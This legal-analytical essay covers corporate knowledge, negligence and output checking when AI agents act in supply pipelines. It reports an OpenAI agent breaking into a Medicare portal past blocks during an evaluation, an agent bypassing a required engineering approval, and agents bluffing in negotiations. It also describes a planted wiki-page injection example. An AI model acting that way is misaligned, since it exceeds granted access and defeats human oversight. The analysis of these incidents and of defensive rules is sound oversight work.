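Later courts have been wary of combining what different employees innocently knew to find that a company had a guilty state of mind. If one clerk knows a fact and another knows a rule, it doesn't follow that anyone was dishonest. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, a federal appeals court looked at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a statement and refused to pool what everyone in the company knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another appeals court threw out a verdict that a contractor had knowingly made false claims for government money, because the instructions had let the jury combine different employees' knowledge even if none of them knew that the claims were false.

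### The unread date and vendor Y's warning

The collective knowledge doctrine does little to show that the purchasing company knew the expiry date, even though it seems well suited to pipelines. The doctrine combines what individual people know, and nobody at the company knew the date. If a warehouse clerk had read it on a paper copy while a colleague approved the order, a court could at least consider combining what the two employees knew.

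The law of notification offers a better argument for treating the company as knowing. DeMott distinguishes an agent's knowledge of a fact from a formal notification, which is a message sent in an agreed or reasonable way to affect legal rights. A notification that reaches someone authorised to receive it is effective against the principal even if that person never passes it on. X's date field probably wasn't a notification, since X was returning data and not giving notice. A contract could change this by providing that any warning X sends to the company's application counts as notice to the company. The company would then have notice when the warning arrived, whether or not any person or model read it.

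Now suppose the relevant knowledge is outside the company. An engineer at vendor Y discovers that Y's checking model passes expired certificates, and Y doesn't tell its customers. Y is probably treated as knowing, because the engineer is its employee and the fault is material to the engineer's job, but the purchasing company probably isn't. Y is an independent supplier selling a service, and it isn't the company's agent unless it has agreed to act on the company's behalf and under its control. The collective knowledge doctrine doesn't change this, because it pools knowledge inside one organisation, and a pipeline made up of several companies isn't an organisation.

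The answer could change if the company had appointed Y as its inspector. Y's wish to keep a paying customer wouldn't trigger the adverse-interest exception, since mixed motives aren't enough, but a bribe from the parts supplier might trigger it. Y's knowledge of the fault also wouldn't be imputed to the company if Y had learned of it in confidence from another client, because of Y's duty to that client.

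The purchasing company could still be liable even if it knew nothing. In the termite example, if the seller owes the buyer a duty to inspect the house and leaves the job to Dora, who doesn't do it, the seller has breached that duty. DeMott stresses that this result doesn't depend on imputing knowledge that Dora never had. Similarly, if the purchasing company had a duty to check certificates and relied entirely on Y, the injured person could argue that the company breached that duty.

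### Evidence from behaviour and reasoning

Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent does not require a mind. In their view, the law uses intent to separate binding promises from casual talk, sort crimes by how blameworthy they are, and identify conduct that creates serious risks. They illustrate the first use with *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious.

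Gervais and Nay would therefore attribute an AI agent's apparent intentions to the people or companies behind it, while denying the agent any legal status of its own. They suggest five factors for deciding when to do so:

- how much initiative the system takes;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
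- how risky the setting is.

A system might meet the threshold for a civil claim and not for a crime.

Researchers tested persistence by asking an agent to build a web server, then introducing missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated licence negotiations, agents bluffed about budget limits that weren't in their instructions. These are small experiments in artificial settings, and they don't show what, if anything, the agents wanted. The main legal use of the results is against deployers, who will find it harder to claim surprise when a system behaves as published tests have already shown.

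None of this settles what the purchasing agent knew about the date, because the factors identify purposeful behaviour, and an agent can pursue an order very persistently while overlooking an expiry date. Gervais and Nay's treatment of wilful blindness is more useful. They argue that if a company deliberately declines to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting, although tests are available, a court may infer that it had the necessary awareness. The purchasing company could have tested its agent with an expired certificate labelled "valid". If it refused because it suspected the agent would accept the certificate, the inference is fair. If nobody thought of the test, the company was careless but not wilfully blind, because it wasn't trying to avoid finding out.

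The chain of thought might also show what the agent had noticed, but it is an uncertain guide to what caused the action. IMDA's paper attributes this weakness to the model producing its reasoning text in the same way as its other output. More reliable evidence may require mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which would complicate a trial.

Even so, if the purchasing agent's reasoning mentioned the correct expiry date, the model had almost certainly received it, because a correct guess would be very unlikely. If the reasoning didn't mention the date, that would be much weaker evidence that the model hadn't received it, since models can leave out information they were given. An employee who read the date in the reasoning before approving the order would have actual knowledge of it, however badly the text reflected the model's computations, and the ordinary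 rule of imputation would then apply.

### When did OpenAI know about the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament on 23 November, gives the following timeline in Australian Eastern time.

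| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
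| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

Other reports date the access to 18 June, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It was still 18 June in California at the time. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

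If a human employee had done this, the employee's knowledge would probably be imputed to OpenAI from 19 June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. An employee who did that to finish an assigned task would not be acting adversely to the employer. If the agent is only an instrument, OpenAI knew when a person first understood the record of what the agent had done, which was no later than 12 August.

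OpenAI could arguably also be treated as knowing from July, when it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. From then on it had reason to suspect other incidents. But the review covered billions of runs, and a general suspicion didn't give OpenAI reason to know about this portal. Wilful blindness also fits poorly, because OpenAI was investigating.

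The 29 days between 12 August and the email raise the separate question of how much a company has to know before it should tell anyone. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary committee much the same explanation on 6 October, but conceded that the company should have warned those affected sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. So for almost three months neither organisation's staff had told the other's about the intrusion, and Services Australia's staff apparently did not know about it.

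Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this enabled the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is a clear improvement, but it exposes a weakness in any rule based on actual knowledge. A company that monitors its agents learns of a breach within days and has to act, while one that never reads its records may never know. Imputation removes this advantage of not monitoring when the agents are human, and the law would need either a similar rule or a duty to monitor for software.

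According to Inc. Russia (2026), a lawsuit filed by California's attorney general on 16 November alleges that OpenAI knew about the possible dangers of its tests and failed to isolate the models properly. The suit mentions the Australian websites among many other incidents. OpenAI rejects the claim that it systematically neglected safety. An allegation of this kind doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have known about the portal in June, only to have known that an agent might do such a thing.

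Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the Australian government has accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review it ordered after the breach. Legislation planned for 2027 will require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. Whether a report counts as immediate depends on the date from which the delay is measured. OpenAI's email came about four weeks after the internal record of 12 August and 12 weeks after the agent's actions. For nearly eight of those 12 weeks, the company may have had no employee who knew there was anything to report.

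## How much should be checked before acting on an output that cannot be audited?

A company that didn't know a certificate had expired may still have been negligent if it should have checked. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not every possible check, and the best-known attempt to define how much care is reasonable comes from a case about an unattended barge.

### The barge *Anna C*

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five other barges were moored outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines, and soon after, all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant, the "bargee", had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank.

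In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose should bear part of the loss. He made the owner's duty depend on the probability that a barge will break loose (P), the seriousness of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand used the algebra only to make the idea clearer and put no numbers into it. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, but said that the bargee could not be expected to stay aboard all the time.

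Hand's reasoning about other people's mistakes applies well to pipelines. The harbour was so busy in wartime that the owner should have expected someone to handle the lines carelessly. A purchasing company should likewise expect vendor X's document tool to be wrong sometimes, even if the errors are entirely X's fault.

A check is useful only if someone will act on what it finds. Hand blamed the bargee's absence for the sinking, because the tugs would have answered a call for help, but not for the barges breaking loose, because the men adjusting the lines would have ignored any protest from him. Under the purchasing company's blocking rule, an objection from checker Y has no effect unless Z objects too.

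Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use under his name. The modern version usually compares the cost of a little more precaution with the loss the extra precaution would prevent. That comparison is more useful here because a check seldom removes the whole risk.

### A formula for checking one result

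Hand's test can be adapted to a single result on which an agent is about to act. As an illustration (no court uses this formula), the company should check the result when

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c + (1-p) \cdot f \cdot g$$

- *p* is the chance that the result is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, and that someone then acts on it.
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through.
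- *c* is the cost of the check.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct results to which the check objects.
- *g* is the cost of a false alarm, such as a delayed order.

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent, and the right side is the burden of checking, including the trouble it causes when nothing was wrong.

Suppose X's tool is wrong about 2% of certificates, a bad part would cause a loss of $50,000, and a $30 check would find 80% of errors. The check would also wrongly flag 5% of good certificates, costing $200 each time. It prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $800 and has an expected cost of $30 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $200 = $39.80, so the company should check.

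Now suppose the tool is wrong one time in a thousand and each error would cost only $500. The same check prevents an expected loss of 40 cents and still costs about $40, so the company should skip it.

The loss, L, is easy to underestimate. It has to include harm to people outside the company, not just the price of the part. L is larger for a $500 bracket that holds up a walkway than for one that holds up a shelf. A company that counted only its own losses would check too little, because it pays for the checks while someone else suffers the injury.

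A company can also reduce L by making an agent's actions reversible. IMDA describes a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week and whose contracts let it reverse them within that time. This limits the loss from an overpriced order, but it won't prevent harm from a dangerous part that someone installs before the review.

The cheapest check in the purchasing example would be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the expiry date with today's date. It would cost almost nothing to run and should produce very few false alarms, so it would be worth having even for the $500 order. It would have stopped the order that caused the injury. It wouldn't catch a date that X's tool had misread or a forged certificate. Someone would have to consult the issuer's register to catch those.

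### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Once a $50,000 order has passed one check of the kind described above, the chance that the certificate is bad falls from 2% to about 0.43%. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would prevent an expected loss of about $171, so it is still worth $40. If the order passes both checks, the chance falls to about 0.09%, and a third check would prevent an expected loss of only about $36, less than its $40 cost. Hiring both Y and Z therefore seems justified, provided that either can block an order alone.

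The calculation overstates the value of Z's check if Z tends to miss the same bad certificates as Y. If Z caught only 10% of the errors Y missed, its check would prevent an expected loss of about $21 and wouldn't be worth $40.

There is now good evidence that AI checkers share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges choosing the better of two responses. Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from different companies, and each judged 91–93% of 400 pairs correctly. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

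What this does to *d* follows from a short calculation. If two judges each have an error rate *q* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that one catches the other's error is

$$d = (1-q)(1-\rho)$$

With *q* = 0.08 and no correlation, *d* is 0.92. With a correlation of 0.56, *d* falls to about 0.4, so the second judge repeats roughly 60% of the first one's errors. For the $50,000 order, the correlation cuts the loss prevented from $920 to about $400. The check still easily pays for itself, but a company that has seen that the checker is 92% accurate may believe it has removed nearly all of the risk when more than half remains.

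Hossain and colleagues also express the overlap as an effective number of judges, $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation. The three frontier models count as 1.41 independent judges, and ten votes from smaller models count as about 3.5. This number measures how much statistical information the votes carry, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

Choosing a checker from another vendor may not reduce shared errors much. In the same experiments, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for judges that all came from Google's Gemini family. A checker can also be more independent simply because it makes more mistakes of its own. Adding five weaker models to a group of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83, but the mixed group's majority vote was right less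 often (91.5%) than that of the three frontier models alone (93.3%).

Earlier work found the same pattern on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when their providers and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. The errors of vendors Y and Z could overlap in a similar way without the purchasing company learning of it.

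Even changing the type of checker may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, and found that the two made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at higher effort settings. The cause is unclear. The judges could share training data or read instructions too literally, or the human raters could disagree about the right answer.

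Other evidence favours outside checkers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much accuracy rose when the system kept only the answers the checker accepted. Accuracy rose least when models checked their own work and most when they checked work from a different model family. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and many of the tasks had answers that are easier to verify than a judgement about which response is better. The two sets of results are compatible. A different model is usually a better checker than the model that made the mistake, but still much worse than an independent checker would be.

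### When nobody knows the error rate

The purchasing company may have no idea how often X's tool is wrong. It doesn't need an exact figure, because the decision depends only on whether *p* is above the break-even point, which is

$$p^* = \frac{c + f g}{d L + f g}$$

For the $50,000 order this is about 0.1%, and for the $500 order it is nearly 10%. A rough estimate of the tool's error rate is therefore enough for cheap orders. If the company tests the tool on 30 certificates and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%. It would need about 3,000 correct results in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At 50 certificates a week, that would take more than a year of real orders, and the company would have to start again whenever X replaced the model inside the tool.

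Uncertainty about *p* is also a reason to check. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the tool is excellent, with an error rate of 0.05%, and a 10% chance that it is poor, with an error rate of 5%. If the tool is excellent, checking a $50,000 order isn't worthwhile. But the expected error rate is about 0.55%, more than five times the break-even point, so the company should check even though it thinks the tool is probably good enough not to need it.

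A supplier that publishes reliable test results for each version can therefore save its customers money. Without those results, customers have to pay for their own tests or check expensive orders indefinitely.

### Relying on experts one cannot second-guess

Long before AI agents existed, people had to decide how much to trust work they couldn't redo. Company directors, auditors and lawyers have different rules about what they must examine before relying on such work.

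Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives directors of Delaware companies the most generous protection. Under subsection (e), directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers and employees, are "fully protected". They can also rely on an outside adviser if they reasonably believe the matter is within the adviser's professional or expert competence, and if the adviser was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. The subsection doesn't require directors to repeat the adviser's work or examine its assumptions.

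In "Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this protection covers only informed reliance. In his view, directors needn't understand how a model works internally, but they should know what it does in the company, make sure someone validates it, and periodically review their reliance on it. They should also respond to signs that the monitoring itself has failed. A fall in alerts can be as worrying as a sudden rise. If Y and Z flagged ten certificates a month and then flagged none, someone should find out whether the suppliers improved or the checkers stopped working.

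This is still a prediction about what courts will do. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled by mid-May on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. The rule is also meant only to protect directors from personal liability, so it wouldn't stop the injured person from suing the purchasing company for ordinary carelessness.

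Auditors, who often need specialists to do things like value a mine or estimate a pension fund's obligations, have to look further into an expert's work. Under ISA 620, the international standard on using an auditor's expert, the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity and understand the field well enough to judge whether the work is adequate. The auditor then considers whether the important assumptions and methods are reasonable, the source data accurate and complete, and the conclusions consistent with the other evidence. The auditor doesn't have to redo the expert's work, but remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

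The American equivalent for outside specialists, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's AS 1210, has similar requirements. Under it, an auditor needs more evidence if the specialist's work matters more to the conclusion, if the risk of a serious misstatement is higher, or if the specialist is less skilled or less objective. This approach is close to the checking formula but doesn't involve a calculation.

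Lawyers have the strictest rule. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers gave a federal court in New York a brief that cited six decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure that what they file is accurate. He imposed the fine partly because he found that Schwartz had seen signs that a case probably didn't exist and had avoided confirming it, which is close to the wilful blindness that courts treat as knowledge.

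Later rulings extend this to lawyers who trusted a colleague or a client. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming fined the lawyer who had used an AI tool $3,000, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the document without checking it. In *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* (2025), two cases that the High Court in London heard together, one solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even if somebody else did the research, as they would check a trainee's work. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with invented quotations and said ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

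| Who relies | The source's competence | How the source was selected | Assumptions and data | The result itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors (Delaware) | Reasonable belief, for outside advisers | Reasonable care, for outside advisers | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Auditors (ISA 620 and AS 1210) | Must assess it, along with objectivity | Part of assessing competence | Must evaluate them | Must judge whether it is reasonable and fits other evidence |
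| Lawyers citing cases | No substitute for checking | No substitute for checking | Not usually relevant | Must confirm that each case exists and supports the point |

Much of the difference comes from how much work the available check takes and how reliable it is. A lawyer can almost certainly find out within minutes whether a case exists, while a director who tried to repeat an engineer's calculations would take weeks and probably get them wrong. By this reasoning, reading an expiry date is much more like looking up a case than valuing a mine, and the purchasing company would have a weak excuse for leaving it to X. Estimating from a scan whether a weld will last ten years is closer to the auditor's position, so the company might reasonably examine X's method and test data and accept the individual results.

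### Do these rules suit software?

The directors' rule lets people check the expert instead of the work. That makes sense if the expert's past competence is a good guide to their present competence. A qualified engineer has passed examinations, has a reputation to lose, can be sued, and is unlikely to become much worse at the job overnight. A model, however, can change overnight under the same product name. Its supplier has a reputation to lose and may be liable, although the contract may exclude much of that liability. These give the supplier reasons to be careful across all its customers, but they are little evidence about any particular output.

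Selecting a vendor with reasonable care is therefore weaker evidence than selecting a human expert with the same care, unless the company repeats its assessment for each version. The auditors' rule is a better model for opaque tools because it also covers the data and assumptions behind a result. But the rule depends on experts who can explain their methods, and X might refuse to explain its own or might not know why its model misreads some certificates.

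Software has a clear advantage over a human expert because it is easy to test. No surveyor would agree to examine 3,000 old certificates so that a customer could count the mistakes. X's tool could examine them in an afternoon, and the company could repeat the test after every update.

Asking a model the same question again also takes little effort, but it is a much weaker test. Schwartz tried it in *Mata*. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) studied it with six small models that answer questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than errors by other models. When the models solved a problem again from the beginning, with their earlier wrong answer hidden, they produced the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

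Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first identified a small visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative. It then examined that detail in a fresh conversation, without seeing either answer, and the original answer was kept or rejected based on what it observed. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones. These results come from small models doing a hard visual task, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier model would read a certificate. The approach still seems sensible for purchasing, where "What date is printed next to 'valid until'?" is a better second question than "Are you sure the certificate is valid?"

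### Should a fast agent check everything?

Agents can check more than people can, and some would conclude that they should. An agent can consult a register in seconds, while a human buyer who spends an hour on each certificate won't get through many orders. Speed also increases the harm from an unnoticed fault. An agent that misunderstands one supplier's certificates might place five hundred bad orders in the time a human buyer would place five before a colleague noticed.

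This argument is right about *c*, the cost of the check, but it leaves out false alarms. Even if checking the $500 order were free, the check would prevent an expected loss of only 40 cents, while false alarms would cost about $10 per order. With these figures, a free check is worth running only if the tool is wrong more than 2.4% of the time. An agent that checked 10,000 mostly correct results a day would raise about 500 false alarms, and a person would probably have to deal with many of them.

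Checks that repeat the original work defeat much of the purpose of delegation. If an employee has to read every certificate after the agent has processed it, the company's staff are still doing the work the agent was meant to do. IMDA's working group raised a similar worry that constant monitoring could become a large burden for ordinary users of general-purpose agents. The objection applies less to checks that don't repeat the work, such as comparing dates or searching a register for a certificate number.

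The group discussed adjusting human involvement to risk, with automated monitoring for routine tasks and human approval for more significant decisions. The purchasing company's software could compare dates on every order, check the register for every safety-critical part, and send a person only the cases where the two conflict. The company could also check a random sample of cheap orders to see whether the tool's error rate has changed, and set a daily limit on orders to contain undetected faults. The company can use the formula to debate these choices, but the formula doesn't provide the numbers, and a company could easily pick figures that justify the checks it already has.

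### The designers' duty and the agent's rule

"The agent should have checked" can mean that the pipeline's designers should have included a check, or that the agent broke one of its rules. Only the people and companies involved can be negligent. An agent's rule, such as "do not order a part if its certificate has expired", is one way they take care.

A designer has to make some decisions that the agent can't. The agent may see only a part number and not know that the part holds up a walkway, so someone who does know must tell it how serious a failure would be. The designer must also decide whether the application passes on the expiry date, whether the agent may consult the register, and whether one checker's objection is enough to stop an order. If the pipeline is badly designed, an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still order a dangerous part.

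A designer might also write a sensible instruction that the model sometimes doesn't follow. IMDA's working group heard of an agent that had fixed a software bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval. If designers know this can happen, a written instruction may not be reasonable care where the stakes are high. They could instead put the rule in the ordering software, so that no order goes through without an in-date certificate, whatever the model outputs.

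The agent should still have some judgement of its own, because a fixed rule covers only the problems that someone anticipated. A capable model might notice, for example, that two certificates from different factories have the same serial number. Developers try to encourage this kind of attention in their written rules for how models should treat tool outputs. But an agent that pursued every oddity could be as expensive as one that never looked for any, so the designer also has to tell it when to stop and ask a person.

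It is hard to work out what a reasonable designer would have done. IMDA's group couldn't say where the threshold should lie, partly because a developer who gives an agent more freedom specifies less of what it does. Judging a particular omission is easier. The purchasing company received the date, could have compared it with the calendar for a fraction of a cent, and knew that the parts could hurt someone if they failed. So it was probably negligent even if nobody there had thought about expiry dates, though whether anyone deserves moral blame for not thinking of them is a separate question.

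## What are agents told to do with other systems' outputs, and what do they do?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat other systems' outputs. Anthropic's rules are in a constitution for its Claude models, which it released on 21 January 2026 and uses directly in training, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

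Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. The rules are therefore good evidence of what the developers want, but they don't reliably predict what an agent will do with a wrong certificate report.

### Believing an output and obeying it

Suppose the output of vendor X's document tool states that the certificate is valid and instructs the purchasing agent to place the order now and skip the other checks. The agent has to decide separately whether to believe the claim and whether to obey the command. A tool's output can give the agent a good reason to act even if the tool has no authority over it, just as a smoke alarm gives people an excellent reason to leave a building.

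Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* defines "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't simply follow them, but it should take their presence into account when working out what its principals want. If the output of X's tool included a command to skip the other checks, the purchasing agent should treat it mainly as a sign that something was wrong with the tool.

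OpenAI (2025) reaches a similar result with a ranking of instructions called the chain of command. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and then a set of weak defaults. Tool messages, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

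That exception matters in practice because people often delegate authority to a document, and the agent must then judge whether to trust it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Although the user told the model to follow the page, OpenAI wants the model to notice that no IT department would normally ask for this, and to check with the user before changing anything.

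OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since that edition. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 change log mentions an update to the chain of command. But *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the new text with an earlier version and finds the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

Some outputs are hard to sort into claims and commands. A tool might return the message "This service has moved, send requests to the new address". An agent can treat this as a claim about the service's location and use the new address because that helps with the task, but it then has to judge whether the message is genuine. OpenAI tells its models to assess both the tool and the particular endpoint or counterparty, since a reputable tool can still send data to a bad destination. In its example, a web page offers a way to check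 a tax credit by putting the user's social security number into a web address, and the model should look for a more legitimate source instead.

Rules about authority don't stop an agent from acting on an unintentional error. The word "valid" in X's response isn't an instruction, so an agent can follow both documents' rules on commands and still order the part.

### How far to trust the content

Anthropic gives two examples of how far Claude should believe outside sources and leaves other cases to Claude's judgement. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. Trusting the programming tool in this way is close to Reid's default trust in testimony.

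X's document tool doesn't fit either example well. A widely used compiler has many users who would notice if it started producing wrong results. X may have a few hundred customers, and most of them can't tell when a certificate report is wrong. The agent may not know how many customers X has. The case is easier if the model also received the expiry date, because the contradiction is clear evidence of a fault.

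Anthropic also expects Claude to consider what its principals ultimately want. In Anthropic's example, a user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent that noticed the date should report it even if nobody had asked it to check dates.

Anthropic doesn't provide a more exact rule, since it generally prefers to cultivate judgement because rules fail in situations that nobody anticipated. It makes an exception where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. An expired safety certificate seems to be such a case, and so a good candidate for a fixed check in the ordering software.

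OpenAI puts more weight on the action that would follow. Under its October 2025 text, the model should try to detect conflicts that nobody has pointed out, and should ask for confirmation before a potentially costly action when an instruction's source is unclear. If the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. Spending money counts as a side effect, and the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

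The October 2026 edition adds an example close to the purchasing case. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a question about the supplier's bank details. The permission therefore doesn't cover every payment below the limit. One could say the same of the purchasing agent's permission to order parts, which the company presumably gave assuming the certificates were in date.

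Whoever uses the agent can weaken these defaults. OpenAI's rule on controlling side effects used to be root-level, which meant no developer or user could override it. thezvi notes that it is now user-level, so a user can explicitly override it, although this may change little in practice because users could already authorise a great deal. If a deployer tells its agent never to pause an order for confirmation, it would be hard to blame the model's developer when the agent doesn't pause.

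thezvi also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model, or a reader, what to do in difficult cases. The altered wiki page, although it comes from the older edition, has the same weakness. Disabling two-factor authentication is alarming on its face, whereas a false "valid" looks exactly like a true one.

The new edition's list of risks, at least as thezvi summarises it, has a related gap. It covers manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with GPT, and harmful instructions from users or developers. An accidental error in someone else's tool is neither manipulation nor a harmful instruction, and it counts as a failure of GPT only if GPT should have caught it, which is the point in dispute.

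### Directing subagents

Under Anthropic's constitution, a Claude that orchestrates Claude subagents acts as their operator, user, or both, so they should treat its instructions as coming from a principal. The orchestrator should treat what they send back as a conversational input, like a search result, rather than as a principal's instructions.

Agents that belong to other parties are not Claude's principals by default, and Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions. It should be courteous to them if they are courteous, and can treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. Anthropic admits that roles in large automated systems can be ambiguous and says it will probably provide more detailed guidance.

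OpenAI lists creating subagents as a high-risk activity, along with hacking and acquiring resources, and requires a model to have explicit authorisation for any of them. A model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and any subagents they create, stay within the scope the user agreed to and obey later changes, including an instruction to stop. If the purchasing company sets a spending limit, for example, that limit also applies to purchases the agent delegates to a subagent.

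These arrangements prevent a subagent from commanding its parent, but they can make a false claim more persuasive when the parent passes it to a subagent. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts X's report and tells a subagent, "The certificate has been confirmed, so fill in the order." The claim had no authority when it came from X's tool, but the subagent receives it from its principal, along with an instruction it is supposed to follow, and may have no access to X's response. A careful parent would write that X's tool had reported the certificate as valid and include the date. A shared spending limit or a right to stop the subagent would not make up for leaving that out.

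*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests OpenAI built to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. According to CNA, the company said in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

### Do agents notice a defect in the record?

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) describes a large experiment with a simulated supply chain much like the one in the purchasing example. The chain had six steps, from certifying raw materials through manufacture, inspection and freight to intake at a shop. A different agent handled each step and reported whether anything looked wrong and, if so, where the problem had started. Each agent could use only the tools of its own fictional company.

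Arslan put one defect into the record at one of the first five steps. In some cases a quantity contradicted figures already in the record, and in others a required document was missing. No agent saw another agent's report, so an agent that missed the defect couldn't have been copying another agent. The pipelines ran on two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 345,600 requests to each.

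In 59.5% of the GPT-4.1 mini episodes that Arslan analysed, none of the agents named the step where the defect had entered. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 works out at 27%. Several agents can therefore handle a faulty record in turn without any of them identifying the fault correctly. Some agents may still have noticed that something was wrong, since naming the right step is harder than that, and they tended to name the first step whether or not it was at fault.

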